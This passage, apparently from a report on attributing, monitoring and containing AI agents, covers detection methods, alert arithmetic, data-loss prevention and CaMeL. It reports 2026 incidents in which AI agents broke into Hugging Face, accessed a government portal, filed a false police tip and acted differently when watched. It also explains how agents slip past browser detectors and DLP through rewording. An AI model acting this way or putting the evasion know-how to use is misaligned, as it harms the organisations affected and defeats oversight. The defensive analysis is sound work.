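A delegation identifier can't help if the agent acted through Novak's own browser or laptop and no gateway recorded it. The investigator then has to judge from behaviour whether Novak or the agent acted.

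Speed is the most obvious sign that an agent acted. Netwrix's *System logs* (2026) adds that agents correct a failed command and try again almost instantly, waste few steps and generate far more log entries than a person. But ordinary software can do the same. Netwrix's examples include sqlmap, a security testing tool that tries variations of an input until one works.

The content of a retry can be more informative than its timing. If a command fails with an unusual error and a version that fixes exactly that error follows half a second later, a person probably did not type it. A fixed script could have sent it only if its programmer had anticipated the error. Attributing the retry to an agent is still a judgement about likelihood, and it requires a log that keeps the full text of both commands.

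A case from July 2026 shows how much work such an investigation can take. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. It used an AI model to rebuild the timeline from more than 17,000 logged actions, and had to choose one with downloadable weights because a commercial model's safety filters kept reacting to the attack data. Five days after the disclosure, according to Netwrix, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack with no human operator. A company investigating its own agents has an advantage over Hugging Face because it can check the records of both the agents and the systems they accessed.

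Netwrix, which sells software that detects changes to files and settings, argues that security staff should first find out what changed, regardless of who changed it. That is good advice for limiting damage, but an organization using agents will still need to know who acted if it wants to discipline someone or fix the agent.

**Process ancestry** is often better evidence than speed. Operating systems can record which program started which. If Novak uploads a file from the command line, the chain of programs might look like the first line below. If a coding assistant does it, the assistant should appear in the chain:

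```
terminal → upload
terminal → coding-assistant → shell → upload
```

This evidence doesn't depend on how fast or how neatly anyone worked. But someone must have turned on the recording beforehand, and Netwrix points out that the chain isn't visible when the agent's software runs on another machine. The chain can also mislead. If an agent writes a script and schedules it for midnight, the computer's scheduler will appear as the program that started the script. If an agent controls a browser that Novak opened, both act through the same program.

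### Browser signals and their error rates

A website can record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and several groups have measured how well these records distinguish agents from people. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to tell people from conventional bots, then tested the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude controlled a browser. Three detectors labelled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth, XGBoost, labelled none as human, but it relied on features such as missing scroll events, which Choudhary and colleagues consider coincidental and therefore fragile.

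When Choudhary and colleagues added "agent" as a third category and retrained the detectors, the detectors missed no agent sessions, even when the agent replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements. Two features were enough to identify agents: how often the mouse reported a movement, and how much the length of clicks varied. The detectors didn't need any of the features that measured the rhythm the researchers had expected to reveal an agent, which was a pause while the model worked followed by a burst of actions.

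Both features come from Playwright, the software through which Claude controlled the browser. Playwright sends clicks to the page without the stream of signals a physical mouse produces. The detector therefore recognises browser automation, but can't show that an AI model chose the action. A fixed script written by one of the company's testers would probably look the same if it ran through Playwright. This possibility remains open because the study's conventional bots were simulated from assumed statistics. Choudhary and colleagues also expect an agent would escape the detector if it sent mouse and keyboard signals through the operating system.

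In one of their results, a detector that used only the straightness of the mouse's path caught 100% of agents by labelling every session as an agent's. A company buying such a product should ask the vendor how many people its detector mislabels as agents, as well as how many agents it catches.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students who booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of labels that are correct with the share of cases found and have a maximum of 1. Technical details of the browser, such as its fonts and screen size, gave a score of 0.82, while typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour gave 0.999. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each target, and several agents pasted text or filled in fields directly.

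When the detector used behaviour alone, its score fell to as low as 0.63 on types of task that weren't in its training data. With browser details added, the score stayed at 0.93 or above. Instructions can also change an agent's behaviour. When told to type instead of paste, Claude switched from filling in fields to pressing keys, though with less than a millisecond between them. The detector can't name a new agent because it covers only the seven in the study.

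Network signals can help early in a session. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined browser behaviour with details such as how the visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection. In a controlled test, their system distinguished six agents, human users and web crawlers with 100% accuracy, but its F1 score after the first three requests was only about 0.6. That may be too low to block a visitor immediately, but an investigator can use the whole session.

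All three studies used pages or recordings designed to capture this detail. An ordinary mail server's log contains no mouse movements, so a company would have to start collecting them before an incident. Recording how every employee types and moves the mouse is intrusive, and giving agents their own credentials is usually a better way to tell their actions from human ones.

### Slow agents, scripted people and mixed sessions

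If a company attributes only sessions with more than 20 actions a minute to agents, it will mistake slow agents for people. An agent that sends one email every five minutes looks no faster than Novak. Agents can be slow because they wait for their models, other systems and people's approval. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight.

Lowering the threshold would catch more agents, but also more people who use automation. Novak might send 200 delivery notices in a minute with a mail merge. A password manager fills in a login form instantly. An employee who dictates text or works entirely from the keyboard may enter whole paragraphs at once and hardly move the mouse. Under a rule based on these signs, people who rely on assistive technology could be wrongly accused more often than anyone else.

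Sessions in which a person and an agent both act are harder still to label. Novak opens a customer's file, the agent drafts a reply, Novak corrects one sentence and the agent sends it. Labelling the whole session "human" or "agent" would be wrong. Labelling each action separately would be better, but one click gives a detector very little evidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the combined detector needed about a minute of activity before its accuracy levelled off.

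If agents run only a small share of sessions, even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the sessions it flags. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions a month under employees' accounts, and agents run 200 of them. A detector that is right 99% of the time about both groups will flag 198 agent sessions and 98 human ones, so about a third of the flagged sessions are human. A flag is good enough for deciding which sessions to examine first, but not for telling an employee that an agent must have been using their account.

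Few agents identify themselves in a way that anyone can check. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a finding by the security company Arkose Labs that 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose sells protection against bots and fraud, so it benefits from the impression that businesses can't recognise their visitors. Arkose itself also decided which sessions were agents and which were legitimate. The figure concerns customer-facing websites, but a company has much more control over its own agents because it can refuse any that don't present their own credentials.

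Once investigators establish that an agent acted, they still have to work out whose agent it was. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says that an attacker's agent may behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. Baker recommends looking at what happened before and after the access. An attacker usually has to gain extra privileges or move from one system to another first, while an agent doing its assigned work should have a task that explains the access.

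### Attribution from the text alone

Sometimes the text itself is the only evidence left of who wrote it. A customer might forward an email months later, after the company has deleted its logs, or an employee might copy an agent's answer into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical mark in each agent's choice of words.

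A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Implicit execution tracing raises some scores slightly and lowers others, in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key and the preceding tokens. Readers do not notice the change, but over a long passage the favoured tokens appear more often than chance would explain.

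An auditor who holds all the keys can compare each stretch of text with every key and assign it to the agent whose key fits best. Where the best-fitting key changes, one agent probably took over from another.

A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose a key favours half of all tokens at each step. By chance, a passage of 64 tokens would contain about 32 favoured ones. If it contains 40, the agent with that key may have written it, but chance would produce 40 or more in about one in 33 passages. The same proportion in a passage of 256 tokens is 160 favoured tokens, and chance would produce 160 or more in fewer than one in 20,000 passages. A two-line email is therefore weak evidence, even if the method works perfectly.

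In tests with four to six agents, the marking method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Existing marking methods, adapted to the same task, reached 74% to 84%. Without using any marks, two AI models reached 32% at most, but an older statistical method that compares the text with a prototype for each agent reached 73% to 77%. The marks therefore add much less than the comparison with the AI models suggests.

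Nian and colleagues also tested whether the marks help find the agent at fault when a task fails. An AI model read a transcript of the failed task and named the agent responsible, using one of three search methods. The ranges cover all three methods.

| Agents' names in the transcript | Correct agent found without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Still present | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |

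The marks clearly help when the names are gone, but the result is still wrong more than three times out of four. A random guess in a team of five agents would be right 20% of the time. Even with every name in place, the model identified the agent at fault about half the time at best, so knowing who wrote each passage doesn't establish who caused the failure. The test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

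The 22–24% figure measures how often the method identifies which agent was at fault, which is harder than identifying who wrote a passage. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, describes the figure as agent-level attribution, which a reader could mistake for the rate at which the method identifies a passage's writer.

The method works only if each agent writes with its key from the start, which requires control over how the model picks its tokens. A company that rents a model from a provider would usually need the provider's help. Later changes to the text also weaken the mark. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by about 5 percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. These were ordinary changes, and the method isn't designed to withstand someone who deliberately removes or forges marks.

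In a dispute between a person and an agent, the method may also assign a paragraph that Novak wrote to whichever agent's key happens to fit best, because it divides a text only among the registered agents. Even if it correctly shows that agent-07 wrote the email, Novak may have pasted the text into a message and sent it.

### Guiding an investigation and supporting a finding

An investigator can follow a weak lead, because the next record will usually confirm it or rule it out. A disciplinary or legal finding needs stronger evidence, because the person accused may lose their job and can challenge every step. Investigators can judge whether the evidence is strong enough by asking whether it would have looked different if somebody else had acted.

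| Evidence | How it can guide an investigation | What it adds to a finding about a person |
|---|---|---|
| An entry under Novak's name, where agents share Novak's session | Identifies the account to examine | Almost nothing, since the agent's actions leave the same entry |
| Actions grouped by time or trace | Suggests which actions may belong together | Little, as other groupings may fit |
| Speed, retries or browser signals | Suggests whether a person or software acted | Support for other evidence, with a known error rate |
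| A hidden mark in the text | Suggests which agent wrote it | Support on who wrote it, but nothing on who sent it |
| A protected record of which program started the action | Shows whether an agent's software was involved on that computer | Substantial, if the recording was complete |
| A gateway entry with a delegation identifier | Finds everything else done for the same task | Substantial on whose task it was, but nothing on intent |

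Suppose the leaked price had gone out from Novak's account and Novak denied posting it. Typing at human speed wouldn't be enough to prove that Novak did. The evidence would be much stronger if the laptop's records also showed no agent running, the gateway had no matching call, and Novak had confirmed the post with a physical security key seconds before. Those records come from separate systems, so a single fault or forgery is unlikely to explain them all. The company would still have to check that no agent could have reached Slack by another route.

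Clearing Novak can take less evidence. If a protected gateway log shows that agent-07 made the post while working on Lee's task, the company has good reason to drop the accusation, even before it knows why the agent posted it. Lee isn't necessarily to blame, since Lee may have asked for something harmless.

Any behavioural evidence the company relies on should come with the original events, the detector's version and its error rate for people doing similar work. A bare label such as "94% likely human" gives Novak nothing to examine or dispute. Few companies seem ready for this. In Arkose's February survey of 300 business leaders, which Stojan also reports, only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

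In some cases, the evidence will still fit both a person and an agent after the investigator has checked every system. The company should record these cases as undecided. Otherwise, people will assume that whoever is named in the "user" field acted.

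## Monitoring agents while they run

In the email example, the company learned about the disclosure only when the recipient complained the next day. Good records would help it investigate after that, but monitoring could have warned it within minutes. A monitor's usefulness depends on what it watches, how soon it checks and who receives its alerts.

A monitor can check network equipment's records of where data went, as well as the trace and the logs of the gateway, mail server and customer database. If the agent's software connects to an outside website without going through the gateway, the network records may be the only sign of it.

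A monitor that checks each call before it runs can prevent harm, but it delays every call and can't take later steps into account. A monitor that reads the whole run a minute later has more context, but it can't stop an email the agent has already sent. Reviewing a random sample of runs each week costs the least money but catches the fewest problems. If a company reviews 5% of runs, it has a 5% chance of seeing any particular bad run and about a 60% chance of missing all of ten bad runs.

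Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk tests of its models in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. After several incidents in the summer, it added a program that checks for certain dangerous actions before a tool call runs and alerts a person.

That person needs to know what the agent was supposed to do and have the authority to stop it. The head of customer support would see at once that nobody had asked for an account history, but a security analyst on a night shift probably wouldn't.

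### Security, quality, cost and drift

Companies also monitor agents for reasons other than security. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. NIST published the report in March as AI 800-4. The table applies the categories to agent-07.

| Category | What the company might track | Who should hear about a problem |
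|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of emails with the right delivery date | Head of customer support |
| Operational | Failed tool calls, delays, running costs | Engineers |
| Human factors | How often Lee approves emails without opening them | Head of customer support |
| Security | Access to customer records unrelated to the task | Security team |
| Compliance | Whether emails with customer data had the required approval | Compliance staff |
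| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers get worse service | Senior management |

Drift, a change in performance over time, belongs mainly under functionality. Suppose the share of emails with a wrong delivery date rises from 1% to 3% after a model update. Nobody has attacked the company, so a weekly chart for the head of support is enough. Alerting the security team to every wrong date would leave it less time for security alerts.

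An operational fault can be the first sign of a security problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), heavy activity by the company's own test agents caused an outage in an internal software service on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, but the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

The Australian Government's technical standard for AI lists both kinds of monitoring together. It requires agencies to monitor their agents continuously, and suggests watching for actions outside an agent's permitted scope as well as for high processor use and slow responses. It also recommends a "control tower", a central place to see which agents are running, what they cost and what risks they pose. A company can use one display for both kinds of monitoring and still send each kind of alert to different people.

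Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops, which included about 200 outside experts. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how to respond when a monitor found something odd. They lacked agreed baselines for normal performance and reliable sets of correct answers to check agents against. Logs were scattered across many machines. Some employees used AI services through personal accounts, which their employers couldn't see.

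The report collects opinions and doesn't measure how common or serious these gaps are. The workshops took place in spring 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents support at least two of the report's concerns, scattered records and alerts with no clear plan behind them.

### Rules, baselines and a second model

**Fixed rules** describe a specific pattern in advance. A rule for the email example might read:

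```
IF   the gateway blocks an email from an agent
AND  the same agent emails the same recipient within 10 minutes
THEN alert the security team
```

The gateway blocked the first email at 14:01 and the second went out at 14:04, so the rule would have raised an alert that afternoon. Rules like this take almost no compute, and an analyst can see exactly why one raised an alert.

However, the same rule also fires when the agent correctly removes an account number and sends a clean version. Exempting emails that a person has approved would prevent many false alarms, but it would also suppress this alert, because Lee approved the second version. A fixed rule also misses anything its writer didn't think of. If the agent had included the account history in its first email and no filter had blocked it, there would have been no pattern to match. Rules mostly take staff time, since somebody has to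 write them and test them again whenever a log format changes.

A **baseline** is a statistical description of an agent's normal behaviour, and the monitor flags departures from it. Suppose agent-07 completes 50,000 tasks in a month and opens at most six customer records in 99% of them. An alert for more than six would catch a run that opened forty, even if nobody had written a rule about bulk access. It would also produce about 500 false alerts a month, because 1% of normal tasks exceed that threshold.

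A baseline for the length of the agent's emails might have flagged the one containing an account history, which is much longer than a delivery notice. Counting records wouldn't have helped, because the agent opened a normal number of them and sent one message.

A new agent has no history to build a baseline from, and a model update can make an old baseline useless. If the agent misbehaves while the company is collecting data, the misbehaviour becomes part of the baseline. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that tools tuned to normal behaviour may not recognise a thief using a trusted agent's identity until somebody confirms an anomaly. A company has to keep a separate baseline for each agent and type of task, and rebuild it after major changes.

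**A second AI model** can check the record to see whether the agent's actions fit its task. The company would give it Novak's request, the relevant policies, the tool calls and the text of the email. Unlike a rule or a baseline, it could detect that the agent sent an account history when Novak had asked for a message about a late delivery.

The second model can make mistakes, and may judge the same record differently on two occasions. It also reads the planted note in the customer's file, so the note could influence it. It needs a clear statement of what the agent may do. Anthropic advises outside organisations that test its models to tell the monitor the scope of the exercise, and to have it watch the tested model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

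Having a monitor read everything is expensive, especially in real time. In the earlier 20-step example, a monitor that rereads the whole run after every step processes more than ten times as much text as one that reads the finished run once. The company also has to send customer data to another model, which adds another place it could leak from.

These methods work best together. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected a break-in that July. An AI model separated real signals from daily noise in the company's security systems, and the connection between several signals revealed the intrusion. A company with fewer resources could apply fixed rules to every call, check each finished task against a baseline, and have a model read only the runs that either method flags or that include actions that are hard to undo.

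### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls in a month and ten of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. The same effect made a third of the flagged sessions human in the earlier browser detector example, but it is far stronger here because harmful calls are so rare.

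In general, if p is the share of calls that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only one true alert. For half of all alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%. Few monitors are likely to achieve that on their own, but a company can get much closer by changing which alerts interrupt someone.

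The company could sort calls by severity. Suppose 50,000 of the million calls are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and emails to outsiders, and these include eight of the ten harmful calls. The company could page someone immediately for alerts about these calls and review the other alerts daily.

The company could also page someone only when two different detectors flag the same call, for example because the agent opened unusually many records and also tried to email a new recipient. The figures in the table were calculated assuming that each detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, that the detectors' errors are unrelated, and that each alert takes 30 minutes to review.

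| When the company pages someone | Harmful calls caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 5,000 hours |
| Any flag on a hard-to-undo call | 7.2 | 500 | 1.4% | 254 hours |
| Two flags on any call | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 54 hours |
| Two flags on a hard-to-undo call | 6.5 | 5 | 56% | 6 hours |

The last arrangement is the only one in which most alerts are real, but it misses over a third of the harmful calls. Those calls still need a slower review.

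The assumption that the two detectors' errors are unrelated is optimistic. At the end of a quarter, agent-07 might have legitimate reasons to open many records and write to many new recipients, which would set off both detectors. If the second detector flagged a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 2,000 would remain instead of 100.

The monitor can also add up flags over a whole run. Suppose the million calls belong to 50,000 runs of 20 calls each. About 9,100 harmless runs would contain at least one false alarm, but only about 840 would contain two or more. If a harmful run typically includes three suspicious calls, requiring two flags would still catch 97% of such runs. Adding up flags requires every call to carry a task number.

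Reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for faults in the environments where it trains its models, and found that people had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false positives. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful calls and reviewers recognise 90% of those alerts as real, they will act on 81% of harmful calls. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for each real one will probably recognise fewer.

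### What organisations have measured

In the largest published search, Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident among them, dating from January.

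Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%). Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, human review would have taken about 153,000 hours.

These numbers don't give a false alarm rate, because the initial scan was correct to flag any transcript containing a web address. They don't give a detection rate either, because the review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but nobody knows how many it missed.

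Harmful actions by agents may be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's routine monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates equal fewer than 100 and fewer than 2 responses per million, so ten harmful calls in a million is a reasonable assumption. The true rates could be higher, since these figures exclude anything the monitor missed.

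OpenAI reports a more encouraging result. Its monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but they weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI later ran them on the records, it concluded that they would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The actual alert came on 19 July, at least nine days after that page would have gone out.

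However, OpenAI was referring to its August monitoring system, after it had used hindsight from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's retests have the same weakness. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* reports that, in retests, the company's new tools blocked every unwanted action it had described. Catching a known case is the least a monitor should do, and it is little evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one or how often it would interrupt harmless work.

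A company can test its own monitor by planting harmful actions in test runs, but small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the monitor catches 27 of 30 planted cases, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Very low false alarm rates are even harder to confirm. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.0009%, the company would need about 333,000 harmless calls without a false alarm.

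### How long detection took in 2026

Four incidents from the summer of 2026 have fairly detailed timelines. All involved agents that AI developers or testers were running for research or evaluation, some with their usual safeguards switched off, so the incidents may not be representative of ordinary company agents.

| Incident | Activity | Who noticed, and when | When somebody identified the source |
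|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute test | 25–28 July | The institute, 28 July | 28 July, within about an hour |
| Hugging Face break-in | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 20 July |
| Services Australia access | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | By 12 August, but Services Australia learned of it in September |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 28 September, but the police learned of it on 7 October |

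The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had targeted a real software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

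Attribution was quick because AISI ran the agents itself and had the transcripts. But the hour it took started at the alert, three days after the activity had begun. AISI acknowledges that general network monitoring detected the activity after the fact, and that a monitor built to watch the tests could have flagged it sooner. Checking all 122 runs took hours and days more, and revealed 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

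Hugging Face noticed the break-in through its own security signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the intruder's last actions to 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model the agent used.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents communicating in unexpected ways and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise this was significant. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual use of internal credentials, and a day later the investigation connected the agents to Hugging Face. Attributing the break-in took a week from when it ended, mainly because Hugging Face had the evidence of the damage and OpenAI had the records of the agents.

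OpenAI learned of the break-in only about a week after it happened, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* states that the break-in came to light only after that week, which is true only of OpenAI.

OpenAI has since changed who must respond to alerts and how fast. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because each check can take 30 minutes, this rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare.

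**Services Australia**, which runs Australia's Medicare health scheme, waited much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal early on 19 June in Australia (18 June UTC). OpenAI's transcripts contained evidence of the access, and the agent had also created a small test file on the portal's server. OpenAI had documented the access by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs.

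OpenAI then took four more weeks to tell the agency. On 10 September it emailed an address for security tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. Faster detection would have helped, but OpenAI already knew about the access for about a third of the twelve weeks before it sent the email.

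**The false police tip** produced a signal that nobody read. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have possible information about an unsolved murder. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The police had no reason to suspect an AI agent until Anthropic contacted them.

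An Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the model's actions with its instructions might therefore have missed the tip. A rule that flagged every form sent to a government website would have caught it, and might have produced few false alarms.

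In most of these cases, whoever ran the agent noticed before the affected organisation did. Fortune (2026) reports the same of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which none of the organisations involved had detected the intrusions before Anthropic notified them. A company that deploys agents therefore can't count on outsiders to report problems. The published timelines may also make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet.

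### Agents that behave differently when watched

Rao and colleagues report that some AI systems appear to act differently when observed. If so, an agent might look safe to its monitors but still cause harm when it detects no monitoring.

The best reply is to base monitoring on records the agent doesn't write. Agent-07 could describe its work misleadingly, but if it sends an email, the mail server still logs the message. AISI's alert came from network traffic and Hugging Face's from its own security systems, so neither depended on what the agents wrote about themselves. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face explaining how it later matched logs from a system the agents had used against its own platform's logs.

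Still, OpenAI's retrospective test suggests that a model's written reasoning can provide an early warning before any outside system has recorded harm. But it may become less reliable if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic tries to avoid training on this text for that reason, and found that it had accidentally trained on it in a fraction of its training runs. A company that rents a model usually can't check how its developer trained it, so it should treat the reasoning only as a lead to investigate.

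Independent records don't help, though, if the agent behaves well throughout a closely watched trial and the company then relaxes its monitoring. Constant observation may make an agent behave better, but the company keeps that benefit only while the monitoring continues.

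## Preventing agents from leaking data

By the time a monitor reports that agent-07 has emailed an account history, the recipient already has it. Data loss prevention (DLP) is meant to stop the email before it is sent. Vendors designed most DLP software to catch employees' mistakes, such as attaching the wrong file or pasting customer data into the wrong website, and it depends on recognising sensitive data in outgoing content.

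### How conventional DLP recognises sensitive data

The simplest method searches text for a pattern, such as 16 digits in a row. Order numbers can have 16 digits too, so the software also runs a checksum. For a payment card, it doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of 10.

Developers often test with the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111. The Luhn checksum doubles every second digit, which turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, for a subtotal of 22. The other eight digits add 8, and the total of 30 passes because it is a multiple of 10. The checksum removes about 90% of false matches from random 16-digit numbers. Microsoft's DLP software can also look for supporting evidence near the number, such as a keyword.

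Exact matching compares text with a list of real values, so it can catch customer 4471's account number and ignore an order number that looks similar. Microsoft's *Classify data using sensitive information types* describes it as more accurate for structured records.

Document fingerprinting recognises a form by its fixed wording. For example, a company uploads a blank complaint form, and the software looks for documents based on it, whatever the customer has filled in. According to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, only documents that follow the original format match. Microsoft recommends a template of at least 256 characters.

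Trained classifiers learn from examples to recognize a type of document, such as a contract. They handle new wording better, but they estimate a likelihood and sometimes miss a contract or flag another document as one.

A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that a person or a program attaches to a file or email. DLP software can act on the label without analysing the text, which works well unless someone forgets to apply the label.

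Companies usually combine these methods. Microsoft advises starting with patterns and then adding exact matching, classifiers and fingerprints. It also warns that false positives reduce users' trust.

DLP can run in four main places, and an agent may bypass any of them:

| Where DLP acts | What it can check | How an agent may bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Files copied to a USB stick, text pasted into a website | The agent runs on a server, not on an employee's laptop |
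| Network | Traffic leaving the company, if the software can decrypt it | A vendor hosts the agent, so its traffic starts outside the company |
| Email | Messages and attachments | The agent puts the data in a web search or a chat post |
| Cloud service | Files and messages in the services covered | The agent uses a tool from another service |

Microsoft's *Discover and define sensitive information types* lists email, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive as places where data loss prevention (DLP) software can check for sensitive information. A gateway adds a fifth place, where the software can check the arguments of tool calls.

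### Why agents strain these methods

An agent rewrites almost everything it handles. Suppose customer 4471's file contains the test card number and a planted note tells agent-07 to include that number in a reply. The table shows what a simple pattern with a checksum would do.

| What the agent writes | Result |
|---|---|
| 4111 1111 1111 1111 | Blocked |
| "Four one one one, followed by twelve more ones" | Missed |
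| "4111 1111" in one email and "1111 1111" in the next | Missed |

The company can add rules that turn number words into digits and join consecutive emails. The agent could still write the number backwards or in another language, and each new rule blocks more harmless text. Exact matching fails on the same rewrites, and a two-sentence summary of a complaint form doesn't contain the form's fixed wording. If the agent reads a confidential document and writes a new email about it, the email has no sensitivity label unless software copies the label across.

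Agents also combine facts that are harmless separately. Suppose a shared calendar shows that Ortiz is away every second Tuesday, and an expense claim shows parking at a cancer clinic on those days. An agent that explains Ortiz's absences to a customer could disclose an illness that no single record mentions. DLP software that looks for card numbers or medical forms would miss this disclosure because it contains neither.

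Agent-07 needs customer records to do its work, so opening one does not look suspicious. The problem starts only when the contents go somewhere else.

An agent may leak data long before it sends the final email. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) measured leakage through an agent's memory, the documents it retrieved and its tool-call arguments, as well as its answers. It found that memory leaked almost every time the researchers attacked it. Retrieved documents also leaked frequently, but more often only in part.

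*AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models in 1,000 invented healthcare, finance, legal and corporate scenarios. Sensitive data reached the final output less often in multi-agent systems (27.2% of cases) than with a single agent (43.2%). But exposure in the multi-agent systems rose to 68.9% when the benchmark also counted internal channels, such as messages between agents.

The 68.9% is not a rate of disclosure to outsiders, because a message between two company agents may never leave the company. The message still puts the data in another agent's context, and possibly in its memory and logs. A company that checks only outgoing email would miss much of this internal movement. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so the gap between the leak rates for the output and the internal channels is more useful than the exact rates.

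### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control tracks which sources went into a text instead of trying to recognise whether the text is sensitive. Every piece of data has a label, and anything the agent produces from that data inherits the label, even if the agent rewords it. A rule sets which destinations each label may reach.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the set of permitted readers as a label. When an agent combines two sources, only people who may read both may read the result:

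- delivery record: {Novak, Lee, customer 4471}
- internal account notes: {Novak, Lee}
- email based on both: {Novak, Lee}

The software sends a message only if every recipient is in its reader set, the set of people allowed to read it. If customer 4471 isn't in an email's reader set, the software refuses to send the email to that customer, even if the agent has paraphrased every word.

A separate label records whether data is trusted. Text that an outsider could have written is untrusted, and so is anything the agent derives from it. A rule can then forbid consequential actions, such as payments, when untrusted text influenced the decision to take them. This limits prompt injection and does not depend on recognising an attack.

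All of this depends on correct labels. If somebody marks the account notes as readable by the customer, the software will send them. Labels also don't solve the problem with Ortiz if every employee may read both the calendar and the expense claims, because every employee could then read the combined text too.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools.

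In CaMeL the plan is a short program. For Novak's request, it might look like this:

```
record  = read_customer("4471")
address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", record)
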